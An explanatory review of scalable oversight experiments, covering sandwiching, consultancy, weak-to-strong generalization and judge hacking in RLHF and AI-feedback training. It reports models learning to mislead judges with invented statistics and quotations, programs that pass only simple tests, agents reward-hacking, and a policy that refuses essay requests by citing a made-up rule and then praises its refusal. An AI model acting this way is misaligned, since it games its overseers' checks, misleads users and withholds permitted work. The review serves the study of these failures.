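# Experiments on whether non-expert judges can supervise stronger AI systems

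## The problem and how experiments test it

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise AI systems accurately when they are more capable than their supervisors. Developers train and check AI systems using the decisions of a judge, a person or another model that reads an answer and decides whether it is right. A non-expert judge lacks the knowledge, time, source text or ability to check the answer alone. Since 2018, researchers have tested whether such judges decide better when they get help, for example by questioning the model, reading a critique of its answer or watching two models argue.

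### From a judgement to a training signal

A judge's mistake can affect more than the answer being judged, because developers also use judgements to train the model. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes in three steps. First, people rate a set of outputs, often by picking the better of two. Second, developers train another model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. Third, the original model, now called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use a reward model because involving a person in every step of training would cost too much.

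In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge supplies the reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a judge model voted eight times on each solution to a maths problem. If six votes accepted the solution, the policy received a reward of 0.75. Developers rely on RLHF and RLAIF most for tasks where no program can check the answer, such as creative writing or designing experiments.

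Wen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of reward. The true reward measures what the developers want, such as correctness, and determining it may require several experts with no time limit. The human reward is what ordinary raters give under time pressure. These raters take shortcuts, miss subtle errors and approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. The proxy reward is the score from a reward model trained on those raters' judgments, and it reproduces their mistakes. Training raises the proxy reward, but whether it also raises the true reward depends on how closely the two agree on the policy's answers, which change during training.

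Correctness therefore affects training only through the judge's decisions. If a certain kind of wrong answer regularly looks right to the judge, training makes it more common, even if the developers have no bad intent and the model has no plan to deceive. Reward hacking means exploiting errors in the reward signal to earn more reward while the work gets no better or gets worse. It is called judge hacking when the errors are the judge's.

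Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, produced judge hacking on a small scale with school-level maths problems. The judge model saw the problem and a proposed solution, but not the answer key, and judged whether the final answer was correct. In one run the policy had 1.5 billion parameters and the judge had 3 billion. Over 150 training steps, the share of test answers that the judge accepted rose from 69 to 90 percent, while the share that were correct went from 61 to 59 percent. The same training with the answer key as the reward raised the policy's accuracy by about five points, so the policy had room to improve, but training with the judge's reward did not improve it.

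One of the accepted answers shows how closely a wrong solution can resemble a correct one. In the problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out that they drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A judge with 7 billion parameters scored this solution 0.82 out of 1.

A judge does more damage by accepting a wrong answer than by rejecting a good one. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that a false positive teaches the model being trained that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas a false negative only withholds reward from a good answer.

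AI models may already be better at some expert work than the people who would check them. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews of scholarly articles with reviews by well-paid human experts. The AI review ranked higher in 87 to 100 percent of pairs. In *Is AI review better than human review?*, Li (2026) objects that ChatGPT did some of the ranking, and that the former editors who also ranked reviews had not read the papers closely enough to assess their scientific depth. The dispute is therefore partly about who is fit to judge the reviews.

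### What an experiment needs

To measure whether a judge decided well, researchers need to know the right answer, but the situation they care about is one in which nobody knows it. They therefore choose tasks with known answers and hide those answers from the judge. In their 2026 experiments, Kenton and colleagues used the answers only to measure results. They reasoned that a developer who had the answers would train on them directly and not need a judge.

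An experiment needs a judge, a stronger system whose answers the judge must assess, and a gap between them wide enough that the judge does badly alone. It also needs some form of help to test and a baseline, which is a simpler arrangement with the same judge and the same questions. The baseline is necessary because a judge who scores 75 percent with help might have scored 75 percent without it.

The usual design is sandwiching, which Cotra (2021) proposed in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* with the language model GPT-3 in mind. GPT-3 had learned a lot about illnesses and remedies, probably enough to give better health advice than strangers on the internet do. But it was not obvious how people with less medical knowledge could get that advice out of the model, or tell whether it was the best the model could give. Cotra suggested choosing a task on which the model's ability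 lies between that of two groups of people, and looking for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgements. For example, people who cannot program would try to train a coding model to the standard that expert engineers can reach. People who know little economics or physics would do the same for a model that answers long questions in those fields, and people fluent in only one of two languages would do it for a translation model. The experts would score the result. Cotra also agreed with a reader that the experts' data should be kept out of training altogether, because otherwise the non-experts' success might be due to the experts' help.

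The post lists several kinds of help that might let non-expert judges supervise a stronger model. Models could explain technical terms to the judges or find and summarise papers for them. Many people could each take a piece of the problem. The model could explain its answer in terms the judges already understand, and the researchers could train the judges and learn to separate their good judgements from noise. Most later experiments test some version of one of these.

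Sandwiching requires someone who knows better than the model. Cotra suggests starting from the assumption that techniques that worked in sandwiching experiments have a good chance of still working when no such person exists. Every inference from these experiments to systems that surpass all human experts relies on something like that assumption, which sandwiching alone cannot test.

In practice, researchers have simplified the design. Bowman and colleagues, who ran the first sandwiching experiment in 2022, replaced the expert group with a fixed set of correct answers. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) did the same in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, and also replaced the human judges with weaker language models, which are cheaper and faster. Many of the experiments, including theirs, don't train a policy. They measure how well the judge decides and use that as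 a proxy for how good a training signal the judge would give. This is reasonable as a first check, but a judge who evaluates a model's ordinary answers well may do worse once the model has been trained to win that judge's approval.

### Three ways to make a judge weaker

Researchers can give the experts an advantage over the judge by hiding the source text. In this hidden-text setting, the judge gets a question about a story that only the experts can read, and sees only their arguments and the short quotations they choose to reveal. The gap in knowledge is large and easy to control. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used fiction for this reason. Its judges had almost no relevant knowledge beforehand, and in 91 percent of debates they began by giving each answer a probability between 45 and 55 percent. However, the judge's handicap is artificial.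 A person who supervises a very capable system will often have the same documents but be unable to follow the reasoning. Experts in the hidden-text setting may also help just by showing the judge the right passage, which is useful but different from helping the judge check an argument.

A second method is to limit the judge's time. Wen and colleagues gave their human judges the full passage but only three minutes to decide on an answer, and ten minutes to decide whether a computer program was correct. These time limits resemble the conditions of paid rating work, but they provide less evidence about problems that the judge could not solve even in a month.

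The remaining option, the visible-problem setting, is to show both sides the whole problem and use a less capable judge. Elasky and colleagues, for example, paired Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 62.5 percent of a set of abstract visual puzzles on its own, with a judge, Gemini 3 Flash, that solved 12.5 percent. This setting comes closest to the situation that motivates the research, but the size of the gap is harder to state. A judge who cannot solve a problem may still be able to check a solution to it, so the gap in solving ability can overstate the gap in ability to judge.

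### QuALITY

Many of the hidden-text experiments, and some with time limits, use questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset built to test whether models could understand long documents rather than to study oversight. It has 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 texts, most of them science fiction stories and the rest magazine articles and other non-fiction. The texts average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

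The dataset is useful for oversight research because of how its makers sorted the questions. Writers who had read a whole text wrote questions with four options each. Five other people then read each question and its options, had 40 seconds to skim or search the text, and had five more seconds to choose an answer after the text disappeared. A separate group of three or five people read the text with no time limit, and Pang and colleagues dropped questions that this group found ambiguous. A question counts as hard if most of the speed readers got it wrong, and 3,360 questions, almost exactly half, are hard. One of them asks how a character named Sara feels about a Chevrolet advertisement. She regrets having reacted before she watched it to the end, which a reader is unlikely to learn by searching for "Chevrolet".

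So the hard questions require reading the story rather than skimming it. New readers with unlimited time, voting by majority, got 89.1 percent of the hard questions right and 93.5 percent of the whole set. The best model of 2021 got only 55.4 percent of the whole set right, too low a score for it to serve as the expert. Oversight researchers usually cut the four options to two, the correct one and a wrong one. For the wrong one, Michael and colleagues used the option that the careful readers had most often named as the best distractor. They kept only questions on which all the careful readers had agreed and which took more than a sentence or two of the story to answer.

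### What the help has to beat

The simplest baseline is direct answering, in which the judge answers alone. If the text is hidden, this gives a floor, usually close to guessing. The same judge's result with the full text serves as a ceiling. In the visible-problem setting, no text is withheld, and direct answering measures what the judge can do unaided.

Consultancy adds one expert, called the consultant. Michael and colleagues assigned the consultant one of the two answers at random, so the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. The judge knew this, could ask questions over several rounds, and decided when to stop.

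The researchers designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF. In both, one non-expert faces one expert whose word the non-expert cannot simply accept. If raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, RLHF trains a model to sound truthful, and the model may end up defending errors as skillfully as it can. Ordinary models do this only sometimes and in ways that are hard to catch, so consultancy induces it by randomly assigning the expert to argue for the wrong answer in half of cases. This is harsher than real training in one respect, since a real model may well be right more than half the time. The random assignment also gives the judge even odds at the start, as in debate, where two equally capable experts argue for opposite answers.

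In open consultancy, the expert argues for the answer it chose itself. This is closer to how people use models, and researchers have disagreed about whether open or ordinary consultancy is the fairer comparison for debate. The choice greatly affects the judge's score. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments, the consultant model chose the right answer to 88 percent of the questions about a text. A judge who always accepted the consultant's answer, and so provided no supervision, would have scored 88 percent in open consultancy and 50 percent in ordinary consultancy.

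### Measures

The most common measure is accuracy, the share of questions that the judge gets right. A judge guessing between two options would average 50 percent, so a score of 60 percent is only 10 points better than guessing. The practical maximum is below 100 percent because answer keys contain errors and some questions are arguable. Michael and colleagues estimated it at about 92.5 percent for their questions.

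Accuracy can mislead, so many experiments also report the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. If 88 of 100 answers are right, a judge who accepts all of them has an accuracy of 88 percent but a false positive rate of 100 percent. The false positive rate is the alarming figure when the judgments are used to train a model.

A judge is well calibrated if their confidence matches their accuracy, so that answers given with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. To measure calibration, researchers group judgements by stated confidence, compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy, and average the differences, weighting each group by its size. The result is the expected calibration error, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated judge. To encourage honest reports, Michael and colleagues scored their judges by the base-2 logarithm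 of the probability they had given to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Before any deduction for rounds, a judge who stays at 50 percent scores −1, one who puts 90 percent on the right answer scores about −0.15, and one who puts 90 percent on the wrong answer scores about −3.3.

The last measure puts a method's gain in proportion to the gain that was available:

gap recovered = (method − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

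In a hypothetical experiment, judges score 60 percent alone, 75 percent with help and 90 percent when they can read the text. The help recovers 15 of 30 points, or half the gap. If the baseline is instead a consultancy in which the same judges score 70 percent, the help recovers 5 of 20 points, or a quarter of the gap, even though the help is the same.

A small gain can look large when it is reported as a share of a small gap. In the 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the policy reached a peak accuracy of 72.6 percent when it trained against the judge alone, 74.7 percent when it trained with debate, and 77.3 percent when it trained on the answer key. Debate recovered about 45 percent of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key, or about two percentage points. In the invented case, the same gain would be 7 percent of the gap.

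## What strong models learn from judges who get no help

In experiments, strong models trained on a weaker judge's decisions have sometimes become better at the task than the judge, and sometimes only better at winning the judge's approval.

### Surpassing the supervisor

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, produced the first outcome by having a small language model supervise a large one. They trained the small model on correct answers for a task and had it label new examples. Then they trained the large model, the student, on those labels alone, including the mistakes. They also trained the large model separately on correct answers to find out how well the student could have done. In their version of the gap recovered, the accuracy from that separate training is the ceiling and the supervisor's accuracy is the baseline.

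A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would copy the mistakes too and recover none of the gap. Burns and colleagues hoped for more because a large model has already learned a lot before this training begins. A model that can write complicated code, for example, probably has some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked. In that case the labels only have to indicate which part of its existing knowledge the model should report, rather than teach it the task.

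Students beat their supervisors in nearly every pairing, though the margins varied widely. On 22 language tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of a text, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. Burns and colleagues then changed the training objective to reinforce the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent.

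On chess puzzles, where the task was to find the best move, the student could recover more than 40 percent of the gap if the supervisor was close to it in size, but almost nothing if the supervisor was one of the smallest models. Larger students recovered less from the same supervisor. Results improved when the small model supervised a somewhat larger one, which then supervised a still larger one.

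Results were worst for reward modelling, where the student had to predict which of several ChatGPT responses a person would prefer. The student usually recovered about 10 percent of the gap and almost never more than 20 percent, even when supervisor and student were close in size. This is the most worrying of the three results because RLHF depends on reward models.

Burns and colleagues leave open why reward modelling did worse than the language tasks, but two of their experiments bear on the question. In the first, they tracked the student's accuracy during training. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy rose and then fell as it began to fit the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping at peak accuracy, which a developer could not identify without correct answers, added about 5 points to the gap recovered in reward modelling. It added 15 points on the language tasks,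 so overfitting does not explain the difference.

The second experiment first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and responses, without telling it which responses people had preferred. This raised the share of the gap recovered by 10 to 20 percentage points. Combined with ideal stopping, it brought the share to between 30 and 40 percent, close to the results on the other tasks. Plausibly, the student had the relevant knowledge but the weak labels alone did not bring it out. However, some of the responses came from people or stronger models, so the text may also have given the student help that a real supervisor could not provide.

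The experiment may be easier than the real problem. The students were trained on a great deal of human writing, including text much like the tasks, but no one can supply examples of superhuman work. A future model that predicts people well could also easily imitate human errors, whereas these students had difficulty imitating their supervisors' errors. Larger students agreed with those errors less often than smaller ones did, even though the training objective rewarded agreement.

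Later theory points to similar limits. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) bounds the student's error and attributes the main limits to the weak model's accuracy and calibration and to training the student too long on the weak model's labels.

The best measured result came from AI agents. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, published in 2026, two people spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a student with 4 billion parameters and a teacher with half a billion, and recovered 23 percent of the performance gap on a chat dataset. Claude agents then worked for a total of 800 hours and recovered 97 percent. The agents could submit their ideas to a server for scoring, but nobody could build such a server for a task that no one can grade. Anthropic also reported that the agents reward-hacked in ways it had not anticipated. According to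 The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gain vanished when Anthropic tried the method in production. The 97 percent is therefore weak evidence that anyone has a general method, although it is good evidence about one pair of small models.

### Learning to convince

Wen and colleagues looked for the second outcome. They compared a model's answers before and after RLHF on 250 questions from each of two tasks, QuALITY and a set of programming problems. The judges worked under a time limit. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the QuALITY answers, and 10 computing students judged the programs, which they could run on their own tests.

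For QuALITY, Wen and colleagues trained the model against two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two replies. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. Judges in a pilot study had mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers instead rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. This reward matched the human judges' decisions almost as closely as the judges' decisions matched one another.

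In all three cases the judges approved more answers after training, while the share of correct answers barely changed.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' accuracy, before and after (%) | False positive rate, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, judgements of QuALITY arguments | 6.0 | 57.1 → 41.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 59.2 → 51.8 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
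| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 68.7 → 54.3 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

In the first row, the judges did worse than a coin flip would have. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rate rose because the errors became more convincing, not because there were more of them. The judges had not become careless either, since they used the full three minutes on QuALITY both times and spent slightly longer on the programs the model wrote after training.

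In the programming task, training unintentionally rewards wrong programs that look right. A program that handles the simple cases but fails on the difficult ones passes the two simplest tests, so it earns as much as a correct program. Such programs are also easier to write, so training makes them more common, and a judge who checks programs in the same way approves them. After training, the model's wrong programs often passed every test that the judge devised, whereas before training they typically failed the first. These wrong programs were also harder to read than the earlier ones, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so the judges relied more on their tests. On QuALITY, the trained model invented statistics and quotations that the judges believed, and it stopped contradicting itself when it argued for a wrong answer. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness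 instead, the model became more accurate and its errors misled the judges far less often.

It is disputed how far this result applies to ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) and found that the reward models for QuALITY never saw the story. The policy saw only a 482-token fragment, about a tenth of a typical text, and they estimated that 86 to 88 percent of the questions could not be answered from it. When the policy cannot find the right answer and the reward model cannot recognise it, training can teach the policy little except how to sound right.

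Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they cut the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the newer model or its reasoning accounts for part of the difference. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two cases. In the programming task, which they examined less closely, about a third of the problem descriptions were cut off before the end.

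In a longer version of the critique, the original authors replied that many developers shorten texts in this way, and that they had withheld the story to imitate raters who have no time to read it. Withholding the story is a fair way to model a judge who cannot check an answer. Withholding it from the policy is harder to justify, since a strong model under a weak judge normally has the information it needs. The human results still show that training against an uninformed reward can produce errors that mislead people, even those who have the source in front of them. But they are poor evidence of how often this happens when the model could earn the same reward by answering correctly.

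### AI judges in 2026

Studies of AI judges avoid the problem of missing text, because the judge and the policy both see the whole question. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model answer school maths problems and judge its own answers without an answer key. Zhou then trained the model to prefer the answers it had accepted. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while accuracy stayed at about 20 percent. In a control run that rewarded correct answers, accuracy rose slightly and the judge's overestimate did not grow.

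Accuracy was this low because Zhou had made the policy answer without reasoning first. The pass rate can exceed accuracy by no more than the share of wrong answers, so the gap can reach 80 points at 20 percent accuracy but only 16 points at 84 percent. When Zhou let the policy reason, accuracy was about 84 percent and the gap after training was under 9 points. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks near the limit of the policy's ability.

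Other judges had much the same weakness. A judge with 14 billion parameters that played no part in the training accepted 57 percent of the wrong answers at first and 77 percent later. Judges from two other model families also accepted more wrong answers later. Zhou then trained the policy on a reward that required three judges from different families to agree, and the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41 to 73 percent. All these judges assessed how plausible an answer looked, so adding judges did not add an independent check.

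Telling the judge to recompute the answer left the false positive rate at 72 percent. When the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing, with the policy's answer still in view, the rate fell to 1.2 percent. The judge could solve 93 percent of these problems but had been following the policy's answer. This remedy depends on a judge that can do the task. On programming problems, it helped the larger judges but made the smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, slightly easier to fool. A judge that accepts only answers matching its own also rejects every correct answer it could not have found itself, and developers want a stronger model for exactly those answers.

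Many tasks, such as writing an essay, have no single correct answer. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied general requests of this kind in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using the scores of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as ground truth. They trained smaller judges to reproduce those scores and then trained policies against the smaller judges. Policies trained against judges that gave a score immediately reached nearly the highest possible reward, while the large model's scores for the same answers rose and then fell. Bigger judges of this kind, up to 14 billion parameters, delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

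Other judges were trained on the large model's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring. The large model's scores for policies trained against these judges kept rising, slowly at first and then quickly after 700 to 1,000 training steps. Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from one such policy and found the same trick throughout. When asked for an essay on good habits, the policy refused, cited an invented rule against writing essays, added a line marking the end of its response, and then praised the refusal as correct. The large model gave such answers high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the pattern. GPT-4.1, judging a public benchmark of creative writing, preferred this policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 percent of the time. These failures are cruder than the ones Wen and colleagues found, because a person would notice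 at once that there was no essay. But a developer who relied on AI judges would have concluded that the policy was improving greatly.

In tests on fixed answers, a judge trained on the large model's reasoning scored 85.9 and a judge trained without it scored 86.0, where 100 is perfect agreement with the large model. These nearly equal scores did not predict how differently the policies trained against each judge would turn out. Policies trained against the first judge earned high scores from the large model, by whatever means, while the scores of those trained against the second showed the familiar rise and fall. This directly supports the worry that a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor predictor of the training signal it will give.

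### Random errors, systematic errors and pressure

Which outcome occurs depends largely on whether the judge's errors are random or systematic and on how hard the training optimises the reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave the first careful measurements of the second factor, using the design that Liu and colleagues later adopted. One large reward model, which they called the gold model, defined the true reward and labelled pairs of answers. Smaller reward models learned from those labels and served as the proxy. The simplest way to optimise the proxy is best-of-*n* sampling, in which the policy writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The true reward followed this curve:

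R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the original model would write. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. The true reward peaks at d = α/(2β). Beyond that point, the answers get worse even though their proxy score keeps rising. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with β log d in place of βd. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train the policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

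Random error alone should not produce the fall. Suppose that the proxy score is the true quality of an answer plus independent noise, and that both follow a normal distribution. Among answers that score x points above average, the average true advantage is then

x · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, answers that score 4 points above the mean are on average 2 points better than the mean. More noise slows progress, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to systematic errors that appear once the policy's answers stop resembling the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops improving the answers.

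This helps explain why the student models did so well in the experiments by Burns and colleagues. Their supervisor labelled a fixed set of examples, and the training didn't reward students for finding new examples that the supervisor would get wrong. Burns and colleagues also found that students generalised better when the supervisor's errors were harder to imitate. But in reinforcement learning, the policy writes the answers that the judge sees, so once it finds a systematic error in the judgements, it can earn reward from that error repeatedly. Whether the reward models trained by Burns and colleagues would withstand this is untested, and they list it as a question for later work.

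Even without training, selecting the answers a judge prefers can widen the gap between the judge's approval and correctness. On programming problems, Zhou had a judge choose from a fixed pool of answers. With one answer per problem, the share of programs the judge passed was 20 percentage points higher than the share that worked. With the judge's favourite of 16, the gap was 59 points, and the chosen programs were hardly more likely to work than when there was only one answer.

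Adding more labels improves results only slowly. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the attainable gain grows roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and that developers should let the policy move away from the original model only in proportion to log M. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the attainable gain by only about 40 percent. Random labeling mistakes did not change this law in the paper's analysis, though they can lower the gain guaranteed by a given number of comparisons.

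Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models also delay and raise the peak. A larger policy gained less from the training but peaked at about the same distance. This is mildly reassuring for anyone supervising a stronger model, although the study compared only two policy sizes. Gao and colleagues also warned that their curves might not hold once policies could manipulate the reward model. The policies studied by Liu and colleagues look like an early case, since their scores rose sharply after they found a trick that also worked on the large model.

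In all these curves, the gold model's labels are correct by definition, so the curves show how far a reward model departs from its judge. Bigger reward models, more labels and fresh labels can all reduce this difference. They don't correct an error that the judge makes consistently, because a reward model that predicted the judge perfectly would reward the error every time.

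## Judges who question a single model

The simplest way to help a non-expert judge is to let them talk with the model. The judge asks whatever seems useful and then decides, much as people use chatbots every day. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first sandwiching experiment, which tested how well people judge with only this help.

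### Pairs that beat both partners

The model was a 52-billion-parameter assistant that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful. People used it to answer questions from two sets, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions on 57 subjects, many of which require specialist knowledge. QuALITY contains questions about stories. Participants could see the story on the screen but had only five minutes per question, too little time to read it. Every question in both sets had four options, so guessing would score 25 percent.

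Bowman and colleagues hired five people for each of two question sets, MMLU and QuALITY. For each set, they dropped the person who scored highest alone (84 percent on MMLU and 89 percent on QuALITY) as too strong to count as a non-expert. The results therefore come from four people per set and leave out those the model was least likely to help. Each person answered 100 questions with the model and then 100 others without it.

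| | MMLU accuracy (%) | Timed QuALITY accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Weighted vote of four people with model | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Published estimate for experts | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The best prompting method used best-of-*n* sampling on the model's written reasoning, with *n* = 20. People who talked with the model scored about 10 points higher than this method on both tasks.

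On MMLU, people learned to trust the model on single facts and to distrust its arithmetic and its long chains of reasoning. They asked for definitions before they asked about the question itself. They also asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question and cleared the conversation between questions, because the model tended to stick to its earlier mistakes. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and searched the story for them.

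The conversations also made people too confident on MMLU. Their average confidence rose from 54 to 80 percent, while their accuracy rose from 57 to 75 percent. When the four people's combined vote had the maximum confidence of 99 percent, it was right 81 percent of the time.

One MMLU question asked which leadership style produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by the psychologist Kurt Lewin and two colleagues. The correct answer was authoritarian leadership. The person asked the model about it in three separate conversations. In the second, the model said democratic leadership was the most productive, and in the third it denied that authoritarian leadership was. The person chose democratic leadership. Repeating a question can reveal contradictions in a model's answers, but here the model didn't point to the right answer in any of the conversations.

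Bowman and colleagues did not think conversation would be enough to supervise more capable systems. Unlike real supervisors, participants in the experiment saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning worked. This feedback probably made little difference, since participants' accuracy improved by only 0.7 percent on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

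### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

The pairs' success does not show that people caught the model's errors. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the transcripts. On MMLU, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they reached the right answer and 5.6 when they reached the wrong one. They did best when they sent none. The same pattern appeared in a replication Bowman's team had run with a stronger model.

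Harder questions probably lead to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't prove that questioning did harm. But it fits a simple strategy in which judges answer the question themselves if they know the answer and otherwise accept what the model tells them.

Suppose a person faces 100 questions with four options each, knows the answers to 40 and guesses the rest. Alone, they get 40 + 15 = 55 right. The model gets 60 percent right, both on the questions the person knows and on the others. If the person answers the 40 and accepts the model's answers to the other 60, they get 40 + 36 = 76 right. The pair beats the person by 21 points and the model by 16, even though the person detected none of the model's 24 errors on the questions they could not answer themselves.

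Bowman's MMLU figures are close to what this strategy would produce. People scored 57.2 percent alone, so if they guessed blindly whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew about 43 percent of the answers. Deferring to a model that is right 57.2 percent of the time on the remaining questions would raise their score to about 76 percent, and the pairs scored 75.4. The close match is partly luck, since people also have hunches and the model probably does better on the questions that people find easy. But people could gain this much without any skill at judging the model's arguments.

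The strategy works less well as models improve. The pair's advantage over the model is

gain = k(1 − m)

where k is the share of questions the person knows and m is the model's accuracy on those questions. In the example, the gain is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 points. Once the model knows everything the person knows, m is 1 and the gain is zero, however many errors the model still makes elsewhere.

On QuALITY, Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and answer accuracy. They suggest that the strategy helped little there because people had no time to read the story. A person who searches the story for the model's quotation is also checking it against a text the model didn't write. The QuALITY result is therefore better evidence that people can supervise a model by questioning it, at least when they have a source to check.

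### Questions the judge cannot answer

Recchia and colleagues next chose questions that few people could answer alone. Each of 192 people answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. They could talk to GPT-3.5 but not search the web. Half first read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer.

The model alone scored 75 percent. People who only talked with it scored 69 percent, significantly worse than if they had accepted its answer every time. People who also read the two arguments scored 73 percent, not significantly different from the model's score.

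*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the extended version of the paper, reports that people's average score across both groups rose from 55 percent before the conversation to 71 percent after it. Each person had one question that the model had got wrong when the researchers asked it directly, and 72 of the 192 people answered that question correctly. But the 71 percent average implies that people also gave wrong answers to roughly 100 of the 576 questions that the model had got right. They overruled about 38 percent of the model's wrong answers and 18 percent of its right ones. Because right answers were three times as common, people lost more correct answers than they gained by overruling the model.

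For training, such judgements may still be more useful than always accepting the model's answer, which scores higher but rewards every answer equally. Their value depends largely on how people recognised the errors. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model supported the correct answer during the conversation, although it had earlier chosen the wrong one. In 40 others, people drew out contradictions, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that deceives competently or whose false beliefs are consistent.

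On the questions that the model had got wrong, however, people who read the two arguments were more accurate than people who did not. The researchers had not planned this comparison before they saw the data. It suggests that reading the case for the other answer makes people less inclined to defer to the model.

### When research confirms a wrong answer

People in that experiment spent a median of seven minutes per question, which may have been too little, and they had nothing to check the model against. Recchia and colleagues removed both obstacles in their main experiment. They paid 106 freelancers to work through 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers first estimated how likely each of the two answers was to be correct. They then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that the model was "correct most of the time, but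 not all of the time", and revised their estimate. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools, they gave a final estimate.

This setup is open consultancy in which people have time to check the model's answer. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. One task was to pick the better of two Lojban translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral. The translations differed in a single word, and GPT-4's top suggestions were to look up the meanings of the two alternatives.

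The research questions did not help. The researchers had registered three comparisons in advance, and none showed a significant difference:

| | With research questions | Without | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73% | 74% | 0.19 |
| Final log-odds of the correct answer | 1.15 | 1.31 | 0.13 |
| Rise in those log-odds since the first estimate | 1.00 | 1.17 | 0.09 |

The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)), so 1.15 corresponds to about 76 percent and 1.31 to about 79 percent. Among the first 67 people, those with the research questions did significantly worse on all three measures. The difference disappeared among the other 39, who earned a bonus for every correct answer and received slightly different instructions.

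GPT-4's answers were right 75 percent of the time, so neither group did better than someone who accepted all of them without research. A separate group of 10 people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73 percent. Two of them scored 90 and 88 percent, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment. This group was small and the researchers did not assign people to it at random, but its scores suggest that some people can find the answers to these questions when no model has proposed one first.

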